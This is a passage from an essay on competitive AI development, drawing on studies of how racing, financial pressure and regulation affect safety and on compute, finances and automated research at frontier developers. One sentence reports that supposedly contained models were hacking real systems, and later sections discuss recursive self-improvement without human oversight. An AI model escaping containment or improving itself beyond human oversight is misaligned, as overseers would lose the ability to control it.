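If agreements usually preserve the existing order, weaker rivals have good reason to distrust them. Huntington observes that the leading side often proposes a freeze, while the trailing side asks for equality. Between 1905 and 1912, Britain made almost all the proposals for a naval agreement, and Germany saw them as attempts to stop the race when Britain's advantage was greatest. A leading AI company that proposes a pause may meet the same suspicion, even if it is sincere.

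Equality is also harder to arrange among three rivals than between two. Caughley describes a possible dispute in which the United States wants as many nuclear weapons as Russia and China combined, while Russia and China each want about as many as the United States. If all three insisted, they could agree only on having none. There are more than three frontier AI developers, and each might want to match the leader.

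## What happens to safety when competition tightens, money runs short or rules arrive

Few of the races described so far left any record of how much care the racers took. Economists have measured this in other settings by comparing people or companies under heavy pressure with similar ones under less.

### Scientists who hurry their most promising work

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that projects in second place are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and their papers receive 21 per cent fewer citations. A team that keeps improving its work gets a better result but runs a greater risk of coming second, and it usually doesn't know how far its rivals have got.

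Researchers deposit finished protein structures in a public database, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. The scores measure the quality of a team's work, regardless of the protein's importance. Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first in the database for its protein. They used facts available in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the work. Among ordinary laboratories, they compared promising projects (the 90th percentile for predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th percentile).

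Rival teams raced for about 10 per cent of the promising structures and 6 per cent of the unpromising ones. Projects usually took almost two years, but scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical promising structure scores lower than about three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

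Competition seems to explain at least part of the gap in quality, though important proteins may also be harder to work out. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, and the same senior scientist tended to do worse work on more promising projects. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia, which try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the gap should be just as large in the consortia, but it was 0.4 standard deviations smaller. That difference is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative because the consortia may also care a little about being first.

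In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and the others that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but scored only about 3 per cent lower on a list of planned quality checks. Researchers in nine other fields gave broadly similar answers. Scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, so the real effect could be larger. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted gave complete answers.

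Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality, but they normally had to run a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that others had rushed.

Researchers rushed even though the runner-up still got most of the citations, so a race does not need to be winner-take-all to damage quality. They also rushed most on the most important work. If AI companies behave similarly, they will hurry most over their most capable models, which are also the ones that could do the most harm. Unlike a poor protein structure, which a later team can redo, a catastrophe caused by a released model cannot be undone.

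### Airlines and factories that run short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) a year earlier. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with an accident rate about 7.4 per cent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

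Good managers might achieve both profits and safety, but the link between the two became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The link seemed strongest among small airlines, and she found no clear link among the largest. Accidents are too rare to make this difference certain, though reports of lesser hazards between 1981 and 1986 showed the same difference. Rose suggests it may arise because large airlines can raise money more easily or because federal safety inspectors supervise them more closely.

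Her data show no rise in accident risk after 1978, when Congress let airlines compete freely on fares and routes but kept federal safety rules in place. So competition did not make flying more dangerous overall, although it could still have harmed safety at airlines whose profits it reduced.

A later study by Peter Madsen examined 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, according to BYU, the American university where he works. An accident became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent that profits were above or below the target. Perhaps managers who are just short of a target are the most tempted to postpone spending, while those far above or below it have less to gain. Caskey and Ozel similarly reported in 2017 that injury rates were higher at companies that had met or only just beaten stock analysts'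 profit forecasts. An AI company that sells shares to the public will face such forecasts every quarter.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. If a company's debt was higher by 22 per cent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6 per cent higher. Injury rates were related to a company's past debt but not to its future debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

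Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and nobody can point to the accident it prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

To get closer to cause and effect, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

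| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer after a rise in cash flow | They had to guess the size of the windfall |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts about to fall due | 11.9% more after a fall in cash flow | The two groups already differed before the crisis |
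| Changes in the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil companies, at their workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer after a rise in cash flow | Only 19 oil companies |

The percentages are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is larger than most of these companies experienced. The tax holiday and the credit crisis changed injury rates by less than 3 per cent. But all three results point in the same direction, and it is hard to think of a single flaw that would produce them all. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries also rise when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors press it to cut costs.

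These effects are modest. A shortage of money seems to make companies somewhat less careful, but none of the studies found a collapse in safety.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

From the late 1990s, American utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity in competitive wholesale markets. Many people feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors, before and after the change, with those that stayed under price regulation. The competitive reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are rare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The competitive reactors' output also rose by about 10 percentage points.

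Hausman thinks safety improved because shutdowns cost the new owners a lot of money. To use invented numbers, suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day, and a $2 million repair lowers the chance of a 100-day shutdown by 5 percentage points. The repair prevents an average of $5 million in lost profit, so the owner comes out $3 million ahead on average. Under the old rules, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so a utility might lose much less from a shutdown and have less reason to prevent one.

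In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai disputed the result. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results don't show that competition made the reactors less safe.

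However, neither side could measure the risk of a meltdown, so they counted smaller events and assumed that these rise and fall with it. Hausman warns that the law limits how much a nuclear company must pay after a catastrophe, which leaves the company with too little incentive of its own to prevent one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it might not apply to a plant about to shut for good, because its owner has little future profit to protect.

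### When a boom is more dangerous than a squeeze

Mining helps explain why these results differ. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money to spend on safety, but it also loses more in sales for every hour it stops for repairs or training. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that price rises at American metal mines substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. When a mine received more cash but its output was no more valuable, injuries fell.

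Two kinds of pressure can affect safety. A shortage of money makes it harder to pay for precautions, as at small airlines and indebted factories. When speed becomes more valuable, stopping for precautions means giving up more, as at mines during a boom and in laboratories with promising proteins. The owners of nuclear plants had money, and an unsafe plant produced less electricity for them to sell, so the safer choice was mostly also the more profitable one.

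A frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars while its rivals release new models every few months resembles a mine during a boom. It can afford safety research, but it loses a lot by delaying. If investors cut funding across the industry, each company would have less money for safety but might also lose less by waiting, since its rivals would slow down too. We can't tell from the studies which effect would be larger. They do suggest that a funding shortage at one company alone would be worse for safety, because it would have less money while its rivals didn't slow down.

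The nuclear case is encouraging only for failures that interrupt a company's own business. Harm to people who aren't customers may cost a developer little unless an authority can order it to withdraw the model.

### Dividing up the fish

Fisheries show what can happen when a rule removes the reward for being first. Many governments limit the total catch in a fishery and close the season once boats have reached the limit. This protects the fish, but it also makes crews race to catch as much as possible before the closure. In the early 1990s, the halibut season in much of Alaska lasted only two or three days a year, and crews who stayed in port in bad weather could lose most of their halibut income.

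Individual quotas, also called catch shares, give each owner a fixed part of the total catch. A crew can therefore wait for a storm to pass and still catch its share the following week. After Alaska introduced such quotas for halibut in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether this happens generally. They paired each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, and compared the two before and after the change. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened the fishing season.

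Pfeiffer and Gratz measured the effect on danger in 2016, using trips by boats that fish for sablefish off the American West Coast. High wind made a boat 31 per cent less likely to go out while crews were racing, and 82 per cent less likely under individual quotas. They estimate that the switch to quotas cut fishing on days with high winds by 79 per cent. This effect is much larger than any in the studies of airlines or factories, but it comes from a single fishery and measures risky trips, not deaths.

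Displacement can occur with catch shares too. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith found signs in 2016 that some New England boats responded to them by fishing more in neighbouring waters. The quotas can also be unfair, since governments often base them on past catches, which favours established owners over newcomers.

Judging by the fisheries, how an authority divides a limit matters as much as the limit itself. If governments capped the total compute that the AI industry could use but let companies claim it first come, first served, they could make the race worse. Giving each company its own allowance would avoid this, but the companies would still race for customers. Nobody can guarantee them a share of a market that doesn't exist yet, whereas a fishing quota guarantees its owner a share of the catch. Antitrust law would probably stop the companies from dividing the market among themselves.

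### How long rules outlast the alarm

Governments sometimes impose safety rules after a disaster without trying to end the race. About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank in April 1912. It had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, which was more than British law required. The law's lifeboat rules dated from 1894, and regulators had not kept up with the growth of ships. The rules required no additional boats once a ship exceeded 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was about 46,000 tons.

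Thirteen countries signed a convention on safety at sea in January 1914 that required lifeboat places for everyone on board. The First World War broke out before the convention took effect, and it never fully did. But several governments adopted parts of it in their own laws, and countries agreed on a new version in 1929. The current version dates from 1974, and governments still update it. Shipping companies kept competing for the fastest Atlantic crossing until the 1950s, so the rules made passengers safer without stopping the race.

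Rules that follow a disaster can also create new dangers. The *Eastland*, an excursion ship on the American Great Lakes, had a history of instability. In July 1915, its owners added lifeboats and rafts in response to a new federal law. Three weeks later, the ship rolled over beside a Chicago wharf, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton argued that the extra weight on the upper decks was the final cause.

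The sedative thalidomide led to a lasting change in American drug law. Doctors in many countries prescribed it to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and about 10,000 babies were born with serious defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because she doubted the evidence that it was safe. When newspapers reported her story in July 1962, Congress was already considering a drug bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, which had grown out of his investigation of high prices. Congress passed the bill within three months.

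The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. That requirement did little to address the failure in the thalidomide case, because the existing safety law had already let Kelsey block the drug. Alarm over thalidomide helped pass a bill that politicians had written for other reasons. The requirement is still in force more than 60 years later. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half and argued that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

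Both sets of rules outlasted the public's alarm by decades, probably because permanent organisations enforced them and they applied to every competitor. Not all rules last as long. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress placed strict supervision on American banks with assets above $50 billion. In 2018, when the crisis was no longer fresh, it raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. People are more likely to remember a disaster as a turning point if the rules that followed it survived, so the *Titanic* and thalidomide may give too hopeful an impression of how long rules last.

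If an AI accident caused similar alarm, legislators would probably turn to whatever proposals already existed. Kefauver's bill became law quickly because he had spent years preparing it.

### How much AI developers spend on safety

No frontier developer regularly publishes figures that outsiders can check and compare on how much money, compute or staff time it devotes to safety. The 5 per cent of compute in Gan's model, described earlier, is an assumption. Companies don't generally track spending on workplace safety either, so Cohn and Wardlaw found no systematic figures for it. They could use official injury records instead, but AI has no comparable records of harm.

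In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control future AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received that share.

Estimates of staffing depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, including policy. Many of them work at universities and non-profit organisations, so this figure doesn't measure how much the frontier developers invest. Some work also makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions reliably, and a company could count all or none of that work as safety spending.

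Testing time is another possible measure, close to the one Hill and Stein used. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities before a planned release. One tester had been given six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, so the shorter time doesn't prove the tests became worse.

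Independent organisations rate what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published grades for eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

These grades are partly a matter of judgement. In July 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, gave Meta 22 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent for risk management. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The two organisations agreed that Anthropic and OpenAI were the strongest and that no company was doing well. A company can also improve its rating by publishing a better document, without spending more on safety, and a secretive company may be more careful than it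 looks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models. The report found limited evidence of how well such measures work in practice.

We therefore can't yet tell whether competition has reduced AI developers' investment in safety. Researchers would need several years of comparable figures from each company, ideally including compute, staff and testing time. They could then check whether a company tests its models for less time when a rival has just released a better one.

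### What experts expect from competition

Lacking such data, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

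One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance (margin of error 12 to 21.6 per cent) that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments continued their existing practices. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent, while five other risks, including dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10 per cent. The experts therefore seem to consider racing a serious danger, but one that ordinary measures could substantially reduce.

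These percentages summarise beliefs, and nobody has checked them against real outcomes. The study's definition of a catastrophe is very broad. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify, so two experts who gave the same figure may have had quite different events in mind. The 24 risks overlap, so it would be wrong to add their probabilities. Experts who agree to join such a panel may also worry about AI more than other experts do.

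The experts judged that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to the risks overall, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other rule-makers were most responsible for addressing them. This matches the hazard externality in the models, where some of the harm falls on people other than the developers, but the survey doesn't measure how much less companies spend on safety as a result.

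## Physical limits, money, substitutes and decisive leads in the AI industry

Many safety researchers worry especially about models that can break into computer systems or do AI research without human help. Models can already do the first to some degree. Siegler (2026) recounts in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August 2026, even models that their developers had supposedly contained were hacking real systems. The second could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). If the race ends only after that has happened, the ending will have come too late to prevent it, so we need to ask when each ending might arrive as well as how likely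 it is.

### Chips, power and construction

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, has published several estimates of how fast compute is growing. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* covers new chips sold, while Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* covers all the AI chips in the world. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much work those chips can do when they run AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

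| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Capacity to run agents, in one year | 4.6 times |

The world's total compute can't keep growing faster than annual sales for long. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and buys 230 more in a year, so the total grows 3.3 times. If sales then grow 2.5 times a year, the total grows 2.7 times the next year and 2.6 times the year after. Li's figure for one year's growth in raw computing power is also 2.6 times. Some slowdown is therefore likely even if nobody reaches a physical limit, but compute would still more than double every year.

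Electricity and construction could slow it further. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect 43 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The investor Brad Gerstner thought about 25 gigawatts was more realistic. They reply that 40 sites totalling more than 24 gigawatts are already at an advanced stage, most of them more than half built, and that several hundred other sites are at the same stage. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on this construction, so it has some interest in making the subject look important, but sites already being built are better evidence than Gerstner's estimate, which he called a hunch.

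Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move to chips, which a finished building still needs. Companies already seem to want more compute than they can get. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This kind of shortage makes compute expensive but doesn't stop the supply from growing. A true physical limit on compute in 2027 looks unlikely.

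### Could the text run out?

Models also need text to learn from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They measured how much less compute the newer methods and text needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

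If developers run out of good text, they could lose the main source of these gains. No one is producing another internet's worth of text, and filtering the existing internet more carefully only helps up to a point. But Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to think progress will stall, and they did not test AI-written text, which developers widely use for training. Large models may also depend less on careful filtering than the small ones in the experiment, because they have the capacity to learn from poorer text. And model designs may matter more than the factor of 3.7 suggests, since many of them made very large training runs possible.

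### What OpenAI's loss record shows

If shortages of compute or data were already holding developers back, we might see it in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of model loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

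*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

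There are at least three explanations for the change, and they have different implications:

- **AI is speeding up research.** If so, loss could keep falling quickly, or fall faster still.
- **OpenAI is catching up.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused compute to do it with. In that case the fall should slow when the backlog runs out.
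- **The measurement is misleading.** OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and the way its models divide text into tokens changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible.

The catching-up explanation fits the record well. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI had more to catch up on than if it had made steady progress. But the first two explanations could both be partly true, and neither suggests that OpenAI has reached a limit in pretraining. A few more models should help to distinguish between them.

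### Why a limit on compute may move the race

Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scored 149 for capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and developers reward good results. Anthropic therefore fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. A shortage of chips would probably have a similar effect.

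A model's capability can be thought of as depending on "effective compute", which is the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute and efficiency each triple every year (these numbers are invented), so that effective compute grows ninefold a year. If compute stops growing, effective compute still triples each year, so the race continues at half the speed, with a ninefold gain taking two years instead of one.

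There may be a lot of efficiency left to find. Magic, a small AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro using about 50 times less compute, for about $500,000. The company says it had to look for efficiency because it doesn't have 100,000 chips. Chip makers went through the same kind of displacement when heat stopped them from raising clock speeds.

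However, researchers need compute to test new methods, so a shortage would also slow the search for efficiency. Whether a physical limit would help probably depends mainly on how much it slows that search. If experiments are the bottleneck, a chip shortage would reduce both compute and efficiency gains, but if the bottleneck is ideas and labour, companies could make up for much of the missing compute by finding more efficient methods.

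If current rates of progress hold, a physical limit would probably arrive after AI can do most AI research, because so much construction is under way for 2027. A limit might not help safety budgets either. Safety researchers run their experiments on the same chips as everyone else, so a company short of chips would have to choose between safety work, new models and paying customers. In the earlier rough calculation from Gan's model, racing companies responded to a halt in compute growth by putting a larger share of their compute into capability research.

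### What the companies earn and owe

A shortage of money could come sooner. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months (covered in Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". The Journal's figure is compatible with the third-quarter average of $3.3 billion a month. An annual rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, so revenue probably rose quickly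 during the quarter and then levelled off. Two flat months are too few to call a trend. Axios reported in October that Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full, which also makes the two companies hard to compare.

Anthropic plans to raise money by selling shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the new shareholders would have almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. So outside shareholders couldn't vote to cut the safety team. They could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

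The largest commitments are for buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count $1.3 trillion of data centre leases signed in 2026 by mid-October. A lease works much like a debt, because the tenant has to keep paying even if its customers leave. Assuming an average term of 15 years, these leases cost about $87 billion a year, well above OpenAI's annualised revenue. Many companies share that cost, though, and several of them are very profitable.

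### Is a financial collapse coming?

The best case that AI is a bubble starts with the fact that the companies have promised fixed payments for many years, while their income depends on customers who can switch to a cheaper model next month. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) links the bursting of the bubble to the point where scarcity turns to surplus. While compute is scarce, its owners can charge high rents. If supply catches up, rents fall, and loans that made sense at the old rents may go bad. The 43 gigawatts that make a physical limit less likely in 2027 also make a surplus more likely.

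*The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), an anonymous newsletter, forecasts that the industry will invest about $3.8 trillion between 2023 and 2030 and that most of this will be unprofitable. An anonymous forecast isn't strong evidence, but its main argument is reasonable. AI can be very useful while competition passes most of the benefit to customers and leaves the companies little profit.

The best argument against a collapse is that customers want more than the companies can supply. If Sevilla is right about demand, OpenAI's revenue may have levelled off because it ran out of capacity, in which case new data centres would raise it. Revenue that nearly triples in a year can also grow enough to cover a large lease. Several of the biggest spenders don't depend on AI for their income.

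Demand for tokens is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a company can sell many more tokens at prices that don't cover its costs. A more useful figure would be the demand that remains at a price high enough to pay for the chips, the building and the next model, but outsiders don't have it. I think these figures support a serious correction at some point much better than they support a date for it.

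### Who would keep racing after a crash

Google would keep developing AI if investors pulled back, because it can pay for the research out of its other businesses. Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as Siegler points out, so they could rescue either company or absorb its staff and models. Chinese developers might also continue, since American investors don't fund most of them.

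The data centres would also remain. Hunchfox expects some to sell for well below what they cost to build, while AI keeps running. One in Saline, Michigan, is being built for Oracle and OpenAI at a cost of $16 billion (The Week, *Data centers*, 2026). If its owner went bankrupt, a rival that bought it for $8 billion would get its compute for half of what it cost to build. Britain's railways similarly remained after investors lost money on them.

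A crash could therefore come before AI automates AI research, and is more likely to do so than any other ending in this section. But it would probably just reduce the number of companies in the race and delay the rest, which would then get cheaper compute. Gan's finding that the race becomes safer when a company leaves rests on the assumption that the company's compute does not pass to its rivals.

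AI companies in financial trouble would probably cut their safety budgets, because safety research is easier to cut than a data centre lease. The cash-strapped airlines and factories described earlier also became less careful. Cuts at AI companies would matter most if their rivals were not slowing down too.

### Do cheaper models shrink the prize?

The best open-weight models trail the leaders by about three months on Raschka's general measure. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap is roughly how long a leader can charge extra for being ahead.

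Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month more than a cheap alternative would, until an equally good open-weight model appears. With a lead of seven months, the developer earns an extra $14 billion, which more than covers the development cost. With a lead of three months, it earns only an extra $6 billion and would have done better to let somebody else go first.

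Some buyers already settle for less than the best. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two top models, is too high for many tasks. Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. They would like to direct each customer to a suitable model at a reasonable price. However, this position is easier to take because both companies own stakes in the leading developers, and Amazon says it is still working on a frontier model.

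Kan and colleagues built their benchmark around the fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI research itself. In those fields a small advantage might be worth a great deal. A developer that uses its best model to improve the next one also gets a benefit that competitors can't take away by cutting prices. So cheaper models may reduce the reward for selling AI without much changing the reward for automating AI research, which is the one that worries safety researchers.

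Substitution has begun early enough to affect the race, but it has not yet stopped any developer from racing. It probably has mixed effects on safety. A smaller prize makes companies hurry less, as in Gan's model, but lower profits leave less money for safety research. Open-weight models also limit how long a leader's precautions can protect the public. If a developer withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, an open-weight model with similar skill may appear about half a year later, and nobody can recall it.

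### Could a different approach replace today's models?

Full replacement would require a method that made huge training runs unimportant, as jets made fast ocean liners unimportant. The closest recent example is reasoning models such as o3, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. They changed what companies competed on, but the same companies kept the lead.

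In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a pseudonymous blogger compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. The new approach gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year, and Anthropic then appears to have adopted it.

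I suspect that future methods would spread in the same way, because a data centre can run a new algorithm the day after somebody publishes it, whereas a shipping company couldn't turn its liners into aircraft. Magic's efficient training would presumably also work for a company with 100,000 chips. Only a method that needed different hardware, or that gained little from extra compute, would put the large developers in real danger. The figures above show no sign of one, and we can't say when one would arrive or how it would affect safety budgets. Existing safety research might not apply to such a method.

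### How close the leaders are

On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on the index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The order depends on the subject. In Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

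In November, Epoch's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 led by roughly four months. Within about a week, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which was too soon for the lead to persuade any competitor to leave the race.

The index covers only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, and other developers probably have unreleased models too. The true gaps may therefore be larger or smaller than the public ones.

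### Could automated research let one developer pull away?

A small lead might grow if AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic and found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speedup. Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

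A doubling implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Compute has kept growing at about its old rate, so the improvement in methods has to account for the whole speed-up. Methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
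3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and each step depends on a simple model. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation: Anthropic got the same one-off boost from reasoning models that OpenAI had gotten about a year earlier.

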